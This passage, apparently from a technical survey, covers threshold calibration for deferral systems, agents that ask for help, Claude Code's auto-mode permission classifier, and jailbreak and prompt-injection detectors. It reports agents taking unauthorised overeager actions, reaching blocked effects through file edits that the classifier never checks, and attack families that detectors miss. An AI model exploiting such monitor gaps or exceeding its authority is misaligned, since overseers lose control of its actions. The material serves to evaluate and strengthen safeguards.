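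Two groups can share recording conditions as well as individuals. All the cattle came from one herd and were recorded by one camera, and the researchers did not check whether the model also used backgrounds or lighting. Earlier rounds of the face-recognition challenge drew enrolment and test pictures at random from the same set, which allowed unrealistically easy matches between pictures taken under the same conditions, so Kasım and colleagues changed how the pictures were divided.

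### A clean protocol

BC and colleagues' corrected procedure divides the animals into three groups with no overlap. In each of five random divisions, 124 known animals serve for training and enrolment, 50 *validation unknowns* for choosing the model version and the threshold, and 75 *test unknowns* for the final measurement. The researchers train a new model for each division. The same procedure can be adapted to other deferral systems:

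1. Remove duplicates first. Then assign whole individuals or sources to the three groups, not single examples. (Guards need a stricter version that separates whole families of attack, which a later section covers.)
2. Train the model and fit the detector on known cases only, keeping some known cases back for calibration and some for the test.
3. Choose between scores and settings with the validation unknowns. Set the threshold on the held-back knowns, with or without the validation unknowns, and write it down.
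4. Check the test unknowns for familiar content before seeing how the system scores them. Otherwise it is tempting to find fault only with the cases it missed.
5. Run the test once, and report the false-alarm rate and the catch rate at the threshold written down earlier.

If the developers change the system because of the result, the test unknowns have become validation unknowns, and the next test needs new ones.

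The cattle study shows why the third step matters. Its figures of 93.6% and 96.1% still used thresholds chosen on the test strangers. When BC and colleagues instead set the threshold on the validation strangers, aiming to let through 1%, one model let through 1.03% of the test strangers and the other 2.44%. The second model had performed better when the threshold was chosen on the test strangers.

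In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed a measure called *operational open-set accuracy*. The tester chooses a threshold using validation knowns and surrogate unknowns, applies it unchanged to the test data, and measures how well the system both classifies knowns and rejects unknowns. A weight, α, sets the balance between the two. They suggest 0.17 for high-risk uses, where rejecting unknowns matters more, and 0.50 for low-risk ones.

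Two scores can rank differently at a single threshold than they do across all thresholds. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores for ImageNet classifiers. On images of textures, one large classifier's highest probability did better than its highest raw output, 0.782 to 0.764, on a measure that combines all possible thresholds. At the threshold predicted from validation data, the raw output was slightly ahead, 0.765 to 0.761. The differences are small, and the texture images are among those with many familiar objects, but a developer will use only one threshold and needs to know how the system performs there.

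Operational open-set accuracy depends on the surrogate unknowns used to choose the threshold. Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced those in the original protocol with 10,000 images from OpenImage-O, because more than 40% of the originals overlapped with ImageNet and a threshold chosen to reject familiar objects tends to be too strict. The rest of OpenImage-O became one of their four test sets, so the validation and test unknowns for that set came from the same source. The results on NINCO are a better guide to performance on unknowns from other sources. Their own method scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on NINCO, depending on the classifier.

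A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the operating point. If knowns and unknowns count equally, a system that handles 95% of knowns correctly and rejects 60% of unknowns scores 77.5%, the same as one that handles 65% of knowns correctly and rejects 90% of unknowns. Which system is better depends on whether it is used in, say, a hospital or a photo-sorting app, so developers should report both rates alongside the combined figure.

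### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Developers can exclude test unknowns from the data they use to train the detector and set the threshold, but they often can't keep them out of the model's training data. Many systems start from a network that someone else pretrained on a large collection of images or text, which may well include the supposed unknowns.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, measured how much this matters. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the last layer to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10. As unknowns, they used photographs that were not in the pretraining data but came from 30 ImageNet classes that were. For comparison, they used low-resolution scenes from the LSUN collection, which looked unlike the pretraining data. They scored each image by the highest probability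 the classifier gave to any class.

| Pretraining method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, classes met in pretraining | AUROC, LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 90.7% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| BYOL, without labels | 92.2% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| SwAV, without labels | 91.9% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| MoCo v2, without labels | 90.4% | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The four networks were about equally accurate overall and on the LSUN scenes, but they differed greatly on the classes that had appeared in their pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining arranges the images. Pretraining with labels pulls each class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions that the new classifier assigns to its own ten classes. The images are more scattered when pretraining uses no labels, and some land inside those regions.

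Prior exposure can therefore raise or lower a test result. A benchmark made of ImageNet classes may overstate how well a network pretrained with ImageNet's labels would detect something it had never seen. The comparison between the two columns is not exact, since the two sets of unknowns also differ in resolution. The choice of score also affects the result. MoCo v2's AUROC on the ImageNet classes rose from 0.69 to 0.87 with a score that ignores the less important connections in the last layer.

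A model trained on much of the internet can still have unknowns. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Suenderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested models that match an image against a list of names supplied by the user. For these models, an unknown is any object missing from the list, whether or not it appeared in the training data. The models often gave unknown objects one of the listed names. Adding more and more names did not solve the problem, and it made the models worse at both recognising listed objects and rejecting others.

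A claim that a test case is "unseen" should specify which data it was absent from. Developers can keep a case out of the data they use to set the threshold, fit the detector and do any training of their own. They usually can't establish that it was absent from the pretraining data, because they rarely have that data and a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases and descriptions. For example, a guard's underlying language model may have been trained on dozens of blog posts about a well-known jailbreak, even if the guard's developers held out every example.

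A test on a well-known jailbreak is still useful, because many attackers will reuse public methods, and a guard that benefits from being trained on text about them will have the same advantage in deployment. Developers can test newer methods separately, using attacks that first appeared after the model's training data ended. Some of those will be old tricks in new wording, so the catch rate on them may still overestimate the catch rate on an attack that doesn't build on earlier ones.

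## Agents that must decide when to ask for help

A classifier makes one decision about each input, but an agent makes many decisions during a task. At every step, it must either act or ask a person or a stronger system for help, and small risks add up over those steps. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm, an agent that never asks has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 actions without doing any. Some harm is also permanent, so an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't make up for it with good work later.

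An agent's rule for asking for help also affects which situations it meets later. For example, if an expert steers a robot into a corridor unlike any it trained in, the robot may need help again as soon as it regains control. Developers therefore can't treat the situations an agent meets as exchangeable with a calibration sample collected under a different rule.

### Asking for help after the mistake

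Asking for help often may be useless if the agent asks too late. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, but the agent still ran to the right-hand wall and ignored the coin. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the expert and could supply the next action on request.

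The researchers had the first agent ask for help whenever its confidence in its next action fell below a chosen percentile of the confidence levels recorded in training. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on about 20% of steps in the test levels as well. This was the intended rate, but it was a bad sign, because it means the agent was about as confident overall in the changed levels as in the familiar ones. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in an unexpected place. It asked most often at the wall, after it had passed the coin.

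Asking for help still improved the results. But asking at random steps worked significantly better than any rule based on confidence, and about as well as a detector of unusual internal activations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had made its mistake.

They then trained two rules directly on the test levels to see how good a rule could be. With the first, which used the picture on the screen, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the second, which used only the agent's internal activations, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The activations apparently contained no information about the coin, since the agent could succeed in training just by running to the right. If so, no threshold on a score computed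 from them could have made the agent ask in response to the coin.

### Learning to yield and request control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem, which it calls *learning to yield and request control*. An agent, the novice, has mastered its training tasks but faces different ones after deployment, when an expert is available to take over. At each step, a coordination rule decides which of the two acts, including when the novice takes back control. Developers must choose the rule using only the novice and the training tasks, without having seen the new tasks or worked with the expert.

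A good rule achieves a high reward without asking for help too often. Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for each step that the expert controls. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, and they combine the results for several values of α up to 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in a 50-step task, or 0.2 per step, and α is 0.5. Each step of help then reduces the score by 0.1 points. An expert that controls every step scores 5 after penalties, while a novice that asks for help on ten steps and earns 9 points scores 8.

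Developers can't test a rule under the real conditions in advance, so the researchers imitate them with a weakened copy of the agent.

| Part | After deployment | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The trained agent | A copy trained on too few tasks |
| Expert | A person or system the agent has never met | The trained agent |
| Tasks | New tasks | The training tasks |

The copy's mistakes on the training tasks stand in for the mistakes the trained agent will make on new ones. For a rule based on confidence, the method works as follows.

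1. Let the weakened copy attempt 64 training tasks alone, and record its confidence at every step.
2. Take every tenth percentile of those values as a candidate threshold.
3. For each candidate, run the training tasks again. The copy now hands control to the trained agent whenever its confidence is below the threshold.
4. Keep the threshold that earns the most after fees, and use it for the trained agent after deployment.

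The simulation is realistic only if the copy does about as badly on the training tasks as the trained agent will do on the new ones. Ideally, the two average rewards would be equal. To save computation, the researchers accepted any copy whose average reward on the training tasks was at most half of the trained agent's reward on those tasks and at most five times the trained agent's reward on the new tasks. If the trained agent averages 10 points on the training tasks and 3 on the new ones, the ideal copy would average 3 on the training tasks, but any copy that averages up to 5 qualifies.

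Developers must therefore know roughly how well their agent will perform on new tasks. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict a rule's performance without some idea of how different the new conditions are. But developers can't get this estimate from benign training data. The obvious way to get it is to let the agent attempt the new tasks unaided, which developers of a dangerous system want to avoid. They also can't tell from an average reward whether the agent fails through many small errors or one irreversible one.

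The researchers left out environments for which they couldn't make a suitable copy, and noted that their method performed poorly in many of these. The remaining 19 were three sets of grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The results therefore show how well the method works when its main assumption roughly holds.

### Why better thresholds did not help much

Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 rules for deciding when to ask for help, drawn from 23 methods. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, asking at random, with a probability chosen in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods. Thresholds on the agent's confidence clearly outperformed a learned novelty detector in ten environments.

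Methods tuned in the simulation took first place in 14 environments. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because 13 tuned methods were competing with only three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a coin at each step. If all 16 had been equally likely to win, the tuned ones would have won about 15. (The other seven methods trained on the test tasks themselves and served as an upper limit.)

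In a more informative check, the researchers chose among the same candidate rules under the real test conditions instead of in the simulation. Results barely improved in most environments, so the rule chosen in simulation usually performed nearly as well as the best candidate. But when they replaced the candidates with neural networks trained on the test tasks, results improved substantially in ten environments.

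Danesh and colleagues conclude that the main limitation was the candidate rules, because a threshold on a single confidence or novelty score is too simple to identify when an agent needs help. This is plausible, but the networks had also practised on the test tasks with the real expert, so part of their advantage may come from that experience rather than their flexibility. Either way, a team that develops an elaborate rule for asking should compare it with asking at random at the same rate. The benchmark's experts were also programs with a fixed penalty per step, whereas a human expert may be slow, tired or wrong.

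### How asking a mentor can become rare

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can become both safer and more independent. The agent faces *T* situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities across the *T* situations. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. The aim is for the gap between the mentor's overall chance and the agent's to shrink to zero as *T* grows, along with the share of situations in which the agent asks.

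Their first assumption is *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *L* and any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′).

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again.

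That isn't enough on its own. Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. With *L* = 1, the assumption allows the wrong action to carry an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will make about 450,000 mistakes, so a catastrophe is almost certain. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

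The second assumption rules out mentors whose behaviour is this arbitrary. The agent must start with a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough that the agent could learn the mentor's policy if mistakes did little harm. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

The agent then keeps a weight for each possible policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. Otherwise it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not.

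Learning from the mentor limits the number of mistakes. Checking for similarity limits the danger of each one, because if the agent acts only within a distance ε of an earlier answer, a mistake adds at most *L*ε to the risk. The researchers make ε smaller for longer tasks, so the total added risk falls to zero even though the number of mistakes may grow.

Asking becomes rare because each answer also covers the situations around it. In a bounded space, a limited number of answers eventually covers nearly everything the agent will meet. (The full proof needs a more careful count, because an answer makes a situation familiar only for the action that the mentor chose.)

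*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without risking permanently low reward, but a mentor can tell it. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier result, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

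It can take an impractically long time for an agent's requests for help to become rare. The upper bound on the number of requests over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. If we ignore the constants, the bound is about 3% of a million steps when *n* is 1, but 53% when *n* is 10. With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² steps for the bound to fall to 10%. A real agent might ask less often than the bound allows.

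Both results depend on measuring similarity in a way that reflects danger. In a command that deletes a folder, one stray space can extend the deletion to the whole disk. If the agent treats the two commands as similar, it may infer from the harmless one that the other is safe. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good representation would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure distances, not the representation. But developers can't confirm from benign cases alone that the measure places such cases far apart, just as they can't confirm the minimum gap between genuine and fraudulent invoices.

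### Auto mode in Claude Code

The theory compares the agent with its mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor approves dangerous actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that the constant prompts led people to stop reading them carefully. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

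Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without going through the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the user's project this way, because the user can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model that was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version. The model is first told to give a one-word verdict and to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model examines the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

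The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing it into a bad decision, and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. (A separate detector checks tool output for such instructions and warns the agent.)

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real actions in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

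| Stage | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first would block, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 and more than doubled the misses.

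The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate may also be higher because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, and so excludes harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, which is a form of leakage.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history.

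When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session. An occasional false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the agent also gets several attempts. If an agent kept proposing dangerous actions and each had an independent 17% chance of approval, it would have a 43% chance of getting one through before the third block. Real attempts are not independent, and auto mode instructs the agent not to look for ways around a block.

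### The comparison with human approval

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a controlled study comparing auto mode with human reviewers. The reviewers were 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. It then gave the same commands to auto mode.

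| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers also became less careful as they went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that routinely clicking "approve" provides little protection. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should make them easier for a classifier to catch than the overeager actions. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate from this study for either the testers or auto mode. Without one, the catch rates are hard to interpret, because a guard that blocked everything would have caught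 100%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. In this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

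### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which asked the agent to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove old files without fully specifying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

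The total counts reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* let readers work out where the errors occurred.

| Route | Unauthorised: blocked | Unauthorised: allowed | Authorised: blocked | Authorised: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

Nearly half of the misses were file edits that the classifier never examined, so no threshold on its score could have caught them. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file directly.

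Among the actions it examined, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions were no better than chance. It seems to have responded to how drastic an action looked. According to Machine Heart, auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions when requests concerned a single object, but 78% when they covered the widest range. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9% in low-risk settings to 35% in high-risk ones.

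### Why the miss rates differ

Anthropic's 17% and the 81% found by Ji and colleagues are compatible because they come from different kinds of case. Anthropic's cases were actions that people had recognised as going too far, while Ji and colleagues wrote requests that left the limits unclear and also counted file edits that skip the classifier. But the classifier still missed 70% of the actions it did examine. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this remaining difference.

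They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's permission checker missed 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker this.

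Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and resubmitted the same actions to the checkers.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence helped the checkers tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, so both kinds of error fell. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous actions only by blocking more harmless ones too. Stronger models were a poor substitute for the extra sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses from ten of 24 to one, but only because it refused every second-stage request and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23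 to 134.

Some errors remained because the checkers lacked other information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker needs earlier tool output to find out who owns the job. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, adding that output cut misses on such cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic hides tool output from its classifier to keep malicious instructions out, but this also makes it harder to detect errors that depend on that output.

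Codex had a different problem, in that it approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

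The three agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs when the limits were stated from the start. But the sentences stating those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users may not think of every limit, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

Explicit authority also doesn't prevent harm if a command does more than the user realises. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote the source code. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper's alternative first runs the command in an isolated copy of the system and gives the approver a short report of what changed. The report showed the damage, and the agent copied the files itself instead of running the tool.

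### Separate budgets for the parts of a tool call

A single action can also combine harmless and dangerous parts. To pay an invoice, an agent has to supply an amount and an account number. The agent can legitimately take the amount from an email, but hidden text in that email should not be able to change the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each *role*, such as target, credential or message content, its own error budget.

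They count a violation when untrusted text changes a value against the user's wishes and the system lets it through. An overall violation budget can allow a high violation rate in a rare role, just as a low average error rate can hide a rare danger. In their data, about 12% of values were targets, such as recipients and accounts, so an overall budget of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of targets if all the violations involved targets.

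Their method scores each value by how much more closely it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. It then uses conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each role. If a value exceeds its role's threshold, the system replaces it with a trusted one where possible, and otherwise declines to act or asks for help. In a comparison with a 1% limit on violations for targets, separate thresholds kept the violation rate between 0% and 0.3% across six language models. Single thresholds either exceeded the limit, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or left one model almost useless. The comparison used a diagnostic score with access to the attacker's text, so a real system would probably do worse.

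Rare roles are still a problem because they have too few calibration examples for a small budget. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 targets per model, enough for a 1% budget, but at most 22 credentials. They had to pool credentials with other high-risk roles, so successes on one role can again mask failures on another.

The budgets also cover values that nobody attacked, so they give less protection when attacks are rare. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of the values. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that limits the share of attacks that succeed. Both versions require labelled examples of attacks.

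### Acting or deferring as a group

Several models can discuss a question before deciding whether to act and still agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues calibrate the group's combined output instead of each model separately. Each model states a probability for every possible answer, and the method takes a weighted average. It then uses conformal prediction to form a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts if the set has one answer, escalates to a person if it has several, and triggers a separate review if it is empty.

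In tests with three models on multiple-choice questions, with a 5% error target, this intercepted 81.9% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer. But the target applies to all questions, as in Basu's test of stored responses, so the error rate can be higher among the questions the system acts on.

In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues aim to limit wrong actions directly. After each round of discussion, their system finds the most similar discussions in its calibration data and calculates a lower confidence bound on how often the group was right in them. It acts only if that bound is high enough. Their limit on wrong actions is the sum of three terms: the chance that calibration fails, the error rate still allowed when it succeeds, and an allowance for differences between discussions that look similar to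 the system.

Like the mentor theory, the last term depends on assumptions about similarity. The researchers provide checks that can disprove these assumptions but can't prove them. On datasets where the system acted, it automated up to 84% of decisions, with up to 96% accuracy. It used only 9% to 12% of its permitted wrong actions, so it probably escalated many questions it could have answered safely. On harder datasets, it deferred instead of acting unreliably.

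## How far thresholds have transferred in measured cases

Developers of classifiers, guards and agents set thresholds before deployment, and conditions then change. For instance, some of Gao's agent monitors exceeded their false-alarm budgets on new tasks. A threshold *transfers* if it keeps its intended operating point when the traffic, the kind of danger or the model changes. When it doesn't, the easiest remedy is *recalibration*, keeping the score but choosing a new threshold on fresh, usually benign data. Recalibration can't change how the score ranks cases, so it helps only if some threshold on the existing score would work in the new conditions.

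### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues measured how a change in benign traffic affected five detectors of jailbreak prompts, which they tested on four open-weight chat models. Four of the detectors use the chat model's internal workings. One of these, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. The fifth measures only how surprising the text is.

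Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It was then applied to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots. On the ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. The table also gives average catch rates over 12 families of jailbreak for one chat model, Llama 2, before and after recalibration on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts.

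| Detector | False alarms on real prompts, four models | Catch rate, Dolly threshold (Llama 2) | Catch rate, recalibrated (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Surprise of the text | 12.2–17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Recalibration corrected the false-alarm rates. For Llama 2, all five fell to between 4% and 6%, but the catch rates fell too. MTK could reach its 96.5% catch rate only by flagging almost a quarter of harmless requests.

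With a sample of 200 prompts, chance alone would rarely push the true false-alarm rate above about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, false alarms stayed below the rate that the Dolly threshold produced, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. MTK's stored benign examples and the linear probe's training data both include other Dolly prompts, so new Dolly prompts score as unusually ordinary, which lowers the threshold. This explains only part of the problem, because the detector that measures only surprise had it too.

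Thresholds transferred more reliably, though not perfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations. A developer who has no traffic yet would therefore do better to set a threshold on another service's traffic than on tidy instructions.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a similar failure in text-comparison guardrails for agents. The calibrated thresholds raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two language models. On new legitimate tasks, they flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Raising the threshold had also cut correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. The new tasks differed in both their wording and the format of their source material, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

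### How an AUROC of 0.918 can go with a catch rate of 0.2%

The averages in the table hide large differences between kinds of attack. On Llama 3, MTK's recalibrated threshold caught about 95% of the prompts from some jailbreak families but only one in 500 from another, even though that family's AUROC was 0.918.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so families with the same AUROC can have very different catch rates. The three invented families below all have an AUROC of 0.918.

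| How the family's scores are distributed | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A bell curve with the same spread as the benign one | 63% | 75% |
| All just above 91.8% of benign scores | 0% | 100% |
| 83.6% above every benign score, the rest at the benign median | 84% | 84% |

The family that MTK missed resembles the second row. On Llama 2, where its AUROC was 0.942, MTK caught 11.4% of the family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. A slightly looser threshold would have caught the whole family, with about 220 extra reviews per 10,000 harmless requests. But a team without examples of that family would have no reason to choose 7.6% over 5.4%. When scores are this tightly packed, sampling error in a conformal threshold can also determine whether a guard catches nearly all of a family or almost none.

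Other misses occurred because the scores didn't reliably rank attacks above harmless prompts. On Llama 3, the linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586 for the same family, and HiddenDetect's was 0.090, far worse than guessing. No threshold on those scores would catch many of the attacks without flagging a large share of harmless prompts.

Detectors often ranked attacks well above harmless prompts but caught few of them at the chosen threshold. With thresholds recalibrated for 5% false alarms, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family on which their AUROC was 0.85 or higher. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the families, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. The attackers used published methods and didn't adapt to the detectors.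 These catch rates count every flagged attack prompt, whether or not it would have produced anything harmful.

Tehabsim and colleagues fixed the blind spot on Llama 3 by changing the score. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts in the style of the missed family and recalibrated. The catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the catch rate for the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. The method also requires knowing what the missed prompts look like, so it can't be used for a danger that nobody has seen.

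### When a model update moves the scores

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, so replacing the model changes the probe's input even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of benign ones. They then applied both unchanged to updated versions of the models. They tested 18 cases from 16 public updates, all to models with at most 9 billion parameters.

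The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the original, although the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The catch rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a team that tested only on harmful prompts would have thought the guard had improved. When version 0.2 of the instruction-following model replaced version 0.1, false alarms almost disappeared, but the catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

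In the first nine cases, most of which turned a base model into an instruction-following one, the false-alarm rate at least doubled eight times. In the other nine, most of which updated a model that already followed instructions, it doubled twice and more than halved once. A probe's threshold may hold up better after the second kind of update, but the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the comparison doesn't establish this. Thresholds transferred somewhat better with a 5% target, where the rate doubled or halved in six of the 18 cases, compared with 11 at 1%.

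#### The two-moment model

If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order of the scores stays the same and so does the AUROC, but more benign prompts cross a fixed threshold. The same is true if the update also stretches all the scores by a common factor. Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes are enough to explain what happened to false alarms. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ those afterwards. Their *two-moment model* converts each old score into

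μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

and then counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold.

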